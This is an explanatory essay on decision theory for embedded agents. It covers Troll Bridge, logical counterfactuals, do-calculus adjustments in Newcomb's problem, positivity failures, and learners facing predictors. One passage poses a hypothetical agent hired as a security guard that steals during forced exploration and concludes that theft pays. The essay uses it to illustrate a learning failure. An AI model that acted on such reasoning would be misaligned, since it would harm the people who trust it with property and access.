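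This has the same effect as a rule of Vladimir Nesov's, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. As long as the axioms are sound, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to act on the rule. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

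### The better predictor gets less

An agent that chooses well among provable consequences can still end up worse off than a less capable opponent. In a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

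The agent's calculation treats the human's 9 as a provable fact. Writing 1 pays the agent $1 and writing anything higher pays nothing, so 1 is the best reply. But the human could safely write 9 only because the agent replies this way. If the agent always wrote 5, a human who knew this would do best to write 5 too.

The agent is like someone who sees the full box in Transparent Newcomb, except that it learned the crucial fact by calculating rather than looking. To reason its way to a better result, it would have to suppose that the human's reasoning, which it has already simulated, ends in a different number. An updateless agent can ignore an observation when it chooses a policy, but it is much harder to say which of its own calculations it should ignore, because without calculating it has no good reason to believe anything about what programs do.

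*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives formal versions of related problems, in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. Proof-based UDT takes one box in one of these cases and both boxes in another.

### Troll Bridge

Playing chicken leads to a problem of its own. *Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove.

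Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved some better payoff for crossing, such as 10.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for the same act, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But by following the agent's code it can also prove that the agent does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
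4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. That alone is understandable, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

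The agent's mistake is plainer in a version of the problem with probabilities. This agent chooses the act with the higher expected payoff, but plays chicken by crossing if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent concludes from a similar proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays put even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. Even an agent that learns from experience, gradually improving its probabilities for mathematical claims, may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof.

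A commenter under the post thinks the reasoning is sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent. The reply compares this to chess. A player considering a move shouldn't assume that only a lunatic would make it and predict the rest of the game from that assumption. The player has to work out the move's consequences before deciding whether it is mad.

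*Troll Bridge* likens the puzzle to the smoking lesion, with inconsistency in place of the lesion and crossing in place of smoking. Proof search treats the agent's act as one more thing it has learned about the world, much as EDT does. An intervention treats it differently. If r is the probability that PA is inconsistent, then

E[U | do(cross)] = 10 × (1 − r) − 10 × r = 10 − 20r,

and the agent crosses unless r is at least one half. This looks like the right answer, and it counts in favour of interventions. To get it, however, we had to hold the consistency of arithmetic fixed while changing the output of a program. Few people would object to that choice, but it is a choice about which mathematical facts stay the same, and the surgery didn't make it for us.

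### Doing without logical counterfactuals

A robot might learn its source code, do X, and later wonder what would have happened if it had done Y. Since the code returns X, the question seems to require a world where the same code returns Y. Jessica Taylor has proposed two ways to avoid this impossible supposition.

According to the first proposal, there is no fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what its code returns, so either act is possible as far as it can tell. It can use the ordinary "if ... then" to work out what would follow from each act, and choose on that basis. Once it knows what it did, the conditional about Y is vacuously true and no longer useful. One problem with this proposal is that an observer with a faster computer may already know what the code returns when the robot doesn't, so the two can't easily agree on whether the robot chose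 well. Another problem is spurious proofs. If the robot becomes sure of its choice too early, it faces the five-and-ten problem again, and playing chicken to prevent this exposes it to the troll.

In the second proposal, which Taylor came to prefer, the robot's code depends on its policy. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been different, because its programmers would have written something else. Nothing impossible happens in that world, and spurious proofs are not a problem, because a proof about the robot's actual code doesn't apply to a robot with different code. If twins were copied from one original, different code would presumably mean a different original, so both twins would change together. It is less clear whether a twin that aliens had built independently would change too.

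Supposing a different output now means supposing a different past, which may be strange. Suppose a robot has often had to choose between a left path with a reward of 10 and a right path with a reward of 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine that its programmers built a robot that goes right despite that experience. The likeliest world where they did may differ from ours in other ways too, and the reward for going right might be 100 there. The robot would then go right and get 5. Taylor answers that it is stranger still to imagine a program that maximises its reward and picks the 5 anyway. That may be so, but to work out the reward for going right in the actual world, the agent has to keep that reward fixed, even if the imagined world becomes stranger as a result.

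*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sets aside logical counterfactuals. Its agent first works out what CDT would do, then looks for parts of the world that match its own decision process, using the methods people ordinarily use to judge that two algorithms compute the same function. Two algorithms count as equivalent only if someone can construct the match, so the agent would recognize an undisguised copy of its decision process but presumably miss a well-hidden one. This approach narrows the problem to cases where people already agree on what should change together, which may be enough in practice.

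### Is there a fact to find?

One could regard the remaining work as technical, since philosophers have several formal accounts of counterpossibles, Kocurek shows how to keep the probabilities coherent, and proof search can find an agent's copies without help. On the opposite view, there is nothing for a better theory to get right, because no fact determines what would have been true if a program had returned a different output.

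The sceptical view seems right about mathematics itself. When two causal graphs fit the same observations, an experiment could usually tell them apart, so it makes sense to say that one of them is correct. But V := T and V := 1048 + 6288 are both correct, and even someone who knew everything about addition would have no reason to prefer one. More powerful theorem-proving won't help, since every further theorem is true in the same sense as these two.

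Until an agent finishes deliberating, it can still estimate how likely its twin is to cooperate if it cooperates itself. But this estimate is a conditional probability, and it is available only while the agent is uncertain what it will do. Once the agent has ruled out an act, any probability conditional on that act becomes 0/0. Relying on conditional probabilities would also lead an agent to give up cigarettes in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking does not cause cancer.

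Kocurek suggests another standard, usefulness to the agent. There may be no single ordering of impossible worlds or graph of mathematical dependence that suits every case, so agents could learn which ones earn them the most utility in typical problems. A graph learned this way wouldn't have to describe any fact about arithmetic. It would be good if agents that relied on it did well, and to find that out, some of them would have to try acts that looked worse according to the graph.

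## Can an agent inside the world learn the model it needs?

An agent can learn what an act does by trying it or by looking at what happened to others who did. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal bases the predictor's accuracy on objective information, such as its record in past episodes, and suggests that nobody should play more than once. A player who wants to learn from experience therefore has to rely on what happened to other players.

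Suppose that 10,000 people have faced a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and that half of them took one box. Everybody opens the opaque box, so the records show what was in it:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 4,950 players, $1,000,000 each | 50 players, $0 each |
| Took both boxes | 50 players, $1,001,000 each | 4,950 players, $1,000 each |

One-boxers averaged $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. To compare interventions, an agent has to work out how much of that gap the act itself caused.

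### From records to interventions

The do-calculus exists for this purpose. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, states its three rules in terms of blocked paths. A path is a chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks that path. But a variable where two arrows meet head to head, like the householder's broken door, blocks the path unless we condition on it or on anything it influences.

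Let X, Y, Z and W be separate sets of variables.

1. We can ignore an observation, so that P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete the arrows into X.
2. We can replace an intervention with an observation, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
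3. We can ignore an intervention, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete the arrows into X and then the arrows into each member of Z that has no influence on W.

The graph for Newcomb's problem is

disposition → act → winnings
disposition → prediction → contents → winnings.

Write A for the act, B for the contents of the opaque box and U for the winnings. We can always split the calculation by contents:

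P(u | do(a)) = Σ_b P(u | do(a), b) × P(b | do(a)).

Rule 3 turns P(b | do(a)) into P(b). Without the arrow into the act, the only path between act and contents runs through the winnings, where two arrows meet head to head. Rule 2 turns P(u | do(a), b) into P(u | a, b). Without the arrow out of the act, the only path from act to winnings runs back through the disposition, and conditioning on the contents blocks it. So

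P(u | do(a)) = Σ_b P(u | a, b) × P(b),

and everything on the right is in the records. (Rule 1 isn't needed here, but it would let us ignore the prediction once we had set the act and seen the contents.)

Pearl's back-door criterion is a shortcut to the same formula. It is enough to adjust for a set of variables Z if

(i) the act does not influence any member of Z, and
(ii) Z blocks every path between the act and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the act.

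Then P(u | do(a)) = Σ_z P(u | a, z) × P(z). This is a graphical test for ignorability given Z. The contents of the box pass it, and half of the 10,000 boxes were full, so

one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

An agent could therefore learn from the records that taking both boxes gains $1,000, without knowing anything about people's dispositions or the predictor's method.

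The agent would still need the graph. Suppose there is no predictor, and the opaque box has a trapdoor that nearly always drops the million out when somebody lifts the other box. The records could look exactly the same as they would with a predictor. But the act would influence the contents, so condition (i) would fail, and the effect of taking one box instead of both would be the whole $979,000. Looking into the boxes before anybody chose would reveal the trapdoor. But observation alone usually can't test a graph, and Pearl calls this the basic limitation of his methods.

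Sometimes the agent can't see any variable that would block the back-door path. Smokers, for example, may not know who has the lesion. Pearl's front-door criterion can help if the act's whole effect passes through something that the agent can measure. In his example, X is smoking, Z is tar in the lungs and Y is cancer, and a hidden genotype causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking affects cancer only through tar, and the genotype affects tar only by making people smoke, then

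P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′).

The genotype doesn't appear in the formula, so nobody has to observe it.

### A predictor who is never wrong

With a perfect predictor, the records of 10,000 players contain 5,000 people who took one box and found it full, and 5,000 who took both and found the opaque one empty. Nobody took one box and found it empty, or took both and found the opaque one full. The adjustment formula still requires the average winnings of people who took both boxes when the opaque one was full, and with no such people in the records, that average is 0/0.

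The missing cells matter because different rules of the game would produce the same records. One casino might let players keep whatever is in the boxes they take, while another makes anyone who takes both boxes forfeit the million. Their records would match because nobody has ever taken both boxes when the million was there. If an unfilled box pays nothing in either casino, intervening to take one box is worth $500,000 in both. Intervening to take both is worth $501,000 in the first casino and only $1,000 in the second. With the 99% predictor, the payouts to the 50 players who took both boxes and found a million would have shown which rule applied.

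Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as the assumption that the action has some chance of occurring under every combination of confounding variables in a population, and distinguishes a deterministic form from a stochastic one. Roughly, the deterministic form fails when the action cannot occur under some combination, and the stochastic form fails when it could occur but happens to be missing from the sample. If only 100 people had faced the 99% predictor, 50 of whom took both boxes, there would be a 61% chance that none of those 50 found a million. More records would fix that, but not the problem with a perfect predictor.

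Medical researchers face a similar problem. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) tries to separate the effects of surgery from those of the anaesthesia that comes with it. When one set of variables rules out an exposure, researchers can sometimes adjust for a different set. This doesn't work against a perfect predictor. Any variables that block the back-door path must make the act and the contents independent. Since the act and the contents always match, those variables must already determine the act, so overlap fails for them too.

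Without overlap, the do-calculus can also give wrong answers about what is learnable. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, construct a case with two acts, both set by the same hidden coin, so that they are always equal. Each act has an outcome, and a second hidden coin influences both outcomes. The rules imply that the records determine what would happen under any setting of the two acts. But two models fit the records perfectly and disagree about what would happen if the acts were different: the outcomes would match with probability 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other. (The paper gives these figures for the event that both outcomes are 0, which is half as likely.)

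The twins in the prisoner's dilemma are in the same position, because their acts also always match. Nobody could learn what a lone defector gets from records of games between copies. We know it is 3 only because the description of the game includes the payoffs. Similarly, someone who has been told that players keep what they take can work out the $1,001,000 payoff without ever seeing anyone receive it. Newcomb's problem is usually stated with its payoff equation, which is the part an agent facing a perfect predictor couldn't learn from records.

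### Acts that nobody could foresee

An agent might produce the missing cases by experiment. If the players in a trial choose by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, all four combinations of prediction and choice will occur, even if the predictor is never wrong about deliberate choices. In that trial, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one.

However, the trial would give this result whether the predictor normally reads people's thoughts or goes by their height. The forecast can't depend on the coin either way, so the box is full equally often in both groups. An agent therefore can't learn from the trial whether people who deliberately take one box find the million more often because of how they decide. If the predictor could foresee the coin, the one-box group would be far richer, but the trial would no longer hold the contents fixed. A randomised trial isolates the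 effect of an act only if the predictor doesn't foresee the assignment, and the predictor may foresee an agent's ordinary acts.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so careful driving does better in the trial. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, other drivers cut them off and refuse to give way. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of careful driving, but only when other drivers didn't expect it.

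The same thing can happen when an agent experiments on itself. Demski and Garrabrant discuss forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes every available act, regardless of how it rates them. This works well for the $5 and $10 bills. An agent that has to take the ten once in a thousand times will see that it pays $10, so no spurious proof can mislead it about that for long. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing about its normal choices. One way to ensure this is a rule that makes the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

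In their example of how exploration can mislead, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shift pays $500 and that the guard could steal something worth $2,000. An agent that steals only when exploration forces it to, once in a thousand shifts, may still get the job, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing a rare anomaly. The agent will then have recorded $500 for an honest shift and $2,500 for a theft. If it concludes that it should steal regularly, the interviewer will turn it down and it will earn nothing.

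Recording more thefts of the same kind would only make the guard surer that theft pays. Isolating its experiments more carefully wouldn't avoid the problem either. A scientist who shields an experiment from outside influence assumes that whatever led her to set it up doesn't also affect the result. That assumption is false for the guard, because the interviewer examines the program that decides when to steal.

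### Experiments on policies

The guard should compare policies instead. If somebody assigned honest and dishonest policies at random before the interviews, the honest agents would average about $500 a shift and the dishonest ones would earn nothing. A similar experiment in Newcomb's problem would assign people a way of deciding before the predictor examined them. It would measure Δ, which in Sjölander's model is how much more often the predictor expects two-boxing from people taught CDT than from people taught EDT.

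If Δ is 0.98, a few dozen people would be enough to show that teaching EDT makes them richer. With the usual prizes, though, EDT is the better theory whenever Δ is above 0.001. When about half the boxes are full, measuring Δ to within 0.001 takes roughly two million people in each group.

Learning is also difficult because an embedded agent has only one policy at a time. It could try several in turn if it met the predictor repeatedly and the predictor examined it afresh each time. Otherwise it has to learn from agents that resemble it, and those may not vary much. If they all followed EDT, or all followed CDT, with correct models, they would all act alike. Future records would then contain only one act, so overlap would fail. Sjölander notices a "touch of circularity" in EDT, because the agents' model of how acts are associated with results exists before they act, and by acting on it they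 help bring about the facts it describes.

An agent can learn what it needs to follow updateless CDT by experimenting on policies, since the theory's graph contains only physical arrows. FDT also needs logical arrows, which experiments on physical systems don't reveal. Changing one twin's output doesn't change the other's. Editing the program before it is copied does change the copies, but this shows only the original's physical influence on them.

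She could run two independently written programs on thousands of inputs and find that they always agree. This would be good evidence that they compute the same function. But for each input she would see only the output the programs actually give. To draw FDT's arrow, she has to know what the second program would have returned if the first had returned something else on that same input, and no known experiment makes a fixed computation return a different output. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control drops sharply as systems become less similar to it. They ask how this would work and leave the question open.

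### Learners that others can predict

What do learning agents actually do when somebody predicts them? Bell and colleagues studied learners that keep an estimate of the reward for each act, adjust it after every trial, and come to prefer the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent one 5. The average rewards are

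one box: 10p
both boxes: 10p + 5
the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at every value of p, taking both looks better by 5. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 earns 9.5 on average, finds that taking both boxes pays 14 and taking one pays 9, and shifts towards taking both until it earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is among the best available, given that the agent has that policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. A learner that stops exploring while taking one box may never find out that both boxes would have paid 15, so it can keep taking one box and earn twice as much as a better-informed learner.

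Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't settle on this even split, but one that uses the estimates to set the probability of each act can, at least if it increases its preference for higher-valued acts slowly enough. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, such a learner reliably found the best policy, which was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act problem in which learners of this kind almost surely never settle.

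These learners estimate the average reward given each act, which sounds like EDT, but they reach CDT's answer. Once we fix the policy, the act is a random draw that the predictor can't foresee. The policy blocks the only back-door path, so by rule 2 of the do-calculus, conditioning on the act gives the same result as intervening on it. Bell and colleagues note that in many versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The acts then vary for reasons that the predictor can see, and the average rewards depend only on the act, so the same learner would find, by the same method, that one box pays more and would take it.

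A learner can avoid the trap in principle by estimating the value of whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that compares policies in this way. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst case. In their Newcomb experiment, a full box was worth 10 and the transparent box 1. A predictor with accuracy α read the agent's policy of taking one box with probability p, so the agent's average reward was

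10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

When the predictor is 99% accurate, always taking one box earns 9.9 and always taking both earns 1.1. Taking one box is better whenever accuracy exceeds 55%. The agent consistently chose the best policy across a range of accuracies, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes.

This is a weak example of learning, because the experimenters gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on the policy. They acknowledge that there was nothing left to learn. Any agent that maximised the same formula would have done as well. The agent puts each policy into a model that already specifies how the predictor will respond. This is close to intervening on the policy, and it differs from both intervening on the act and conditioning on it.

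The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in another of the paper's experiments, but nobody was predicting its choices. It chose repeatedly between two options, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the 70% option also carried some chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median shortfall compared with the best policy was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that began by giving risky worlds a probability of 1% had a median shortfall of about 610, while one that began with the correct 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it 39.6 short, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probabilities. Considering the worst case protects an agent from a bad model without improving the model.

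### Predicting oneself along with the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that model their own acts instead of deleting the equation for the act. Each agent keeps hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. It predicts its own actions together with its observations, and updates on both. It then chooses by conditioning on its act, as EDT recommends. If it has learned that another agent tends to behave as it does, its cooperating is evidence that the other will cooperate, so two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

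This works without anyone drawing a logical arrow. The agents' prior favors simple hypotheses by halving a universe's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose that describing the agent's program takes 1,000 bits. Adding a second copy to the universe takes perhaps 20 more bits, enough to say "run it again", while adding an unrelated program of the same length takes 1,000 more. The universe with the copy therefore starts out 2⁹⁸⁰ times as probable as any particular universe with an unrelated opponent. Meulemans and colleagues use this to argue that reasoning from similarity follows from a general preference for simplicity. The argument would also apply to a program that aliens wrote independently, if that program really were similar.

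Their guarantee depends on the true universe being among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet for an agent smaller than the world it is modelling. Without it, Demski and Garrabrant explain, a Bayesian learner can still predict almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, but its probabilities may oscillate forever and it may fail to identify causal structure. The condition can even be impossible to meet. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. Meulemans and colleagues avoid such contradictions with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets idealised agents reason consistently about one another but that no physical agent has.

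Even an agent that meets the condition is guaranteed only to learn to predict what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions it doesn't take. If two copies each start out convinced that the other will defect no matter what, both defect, and each sees its prediction confirmed. Because neither ever cooperates, neither can learn from what it observes that its copy would have cooperated too.
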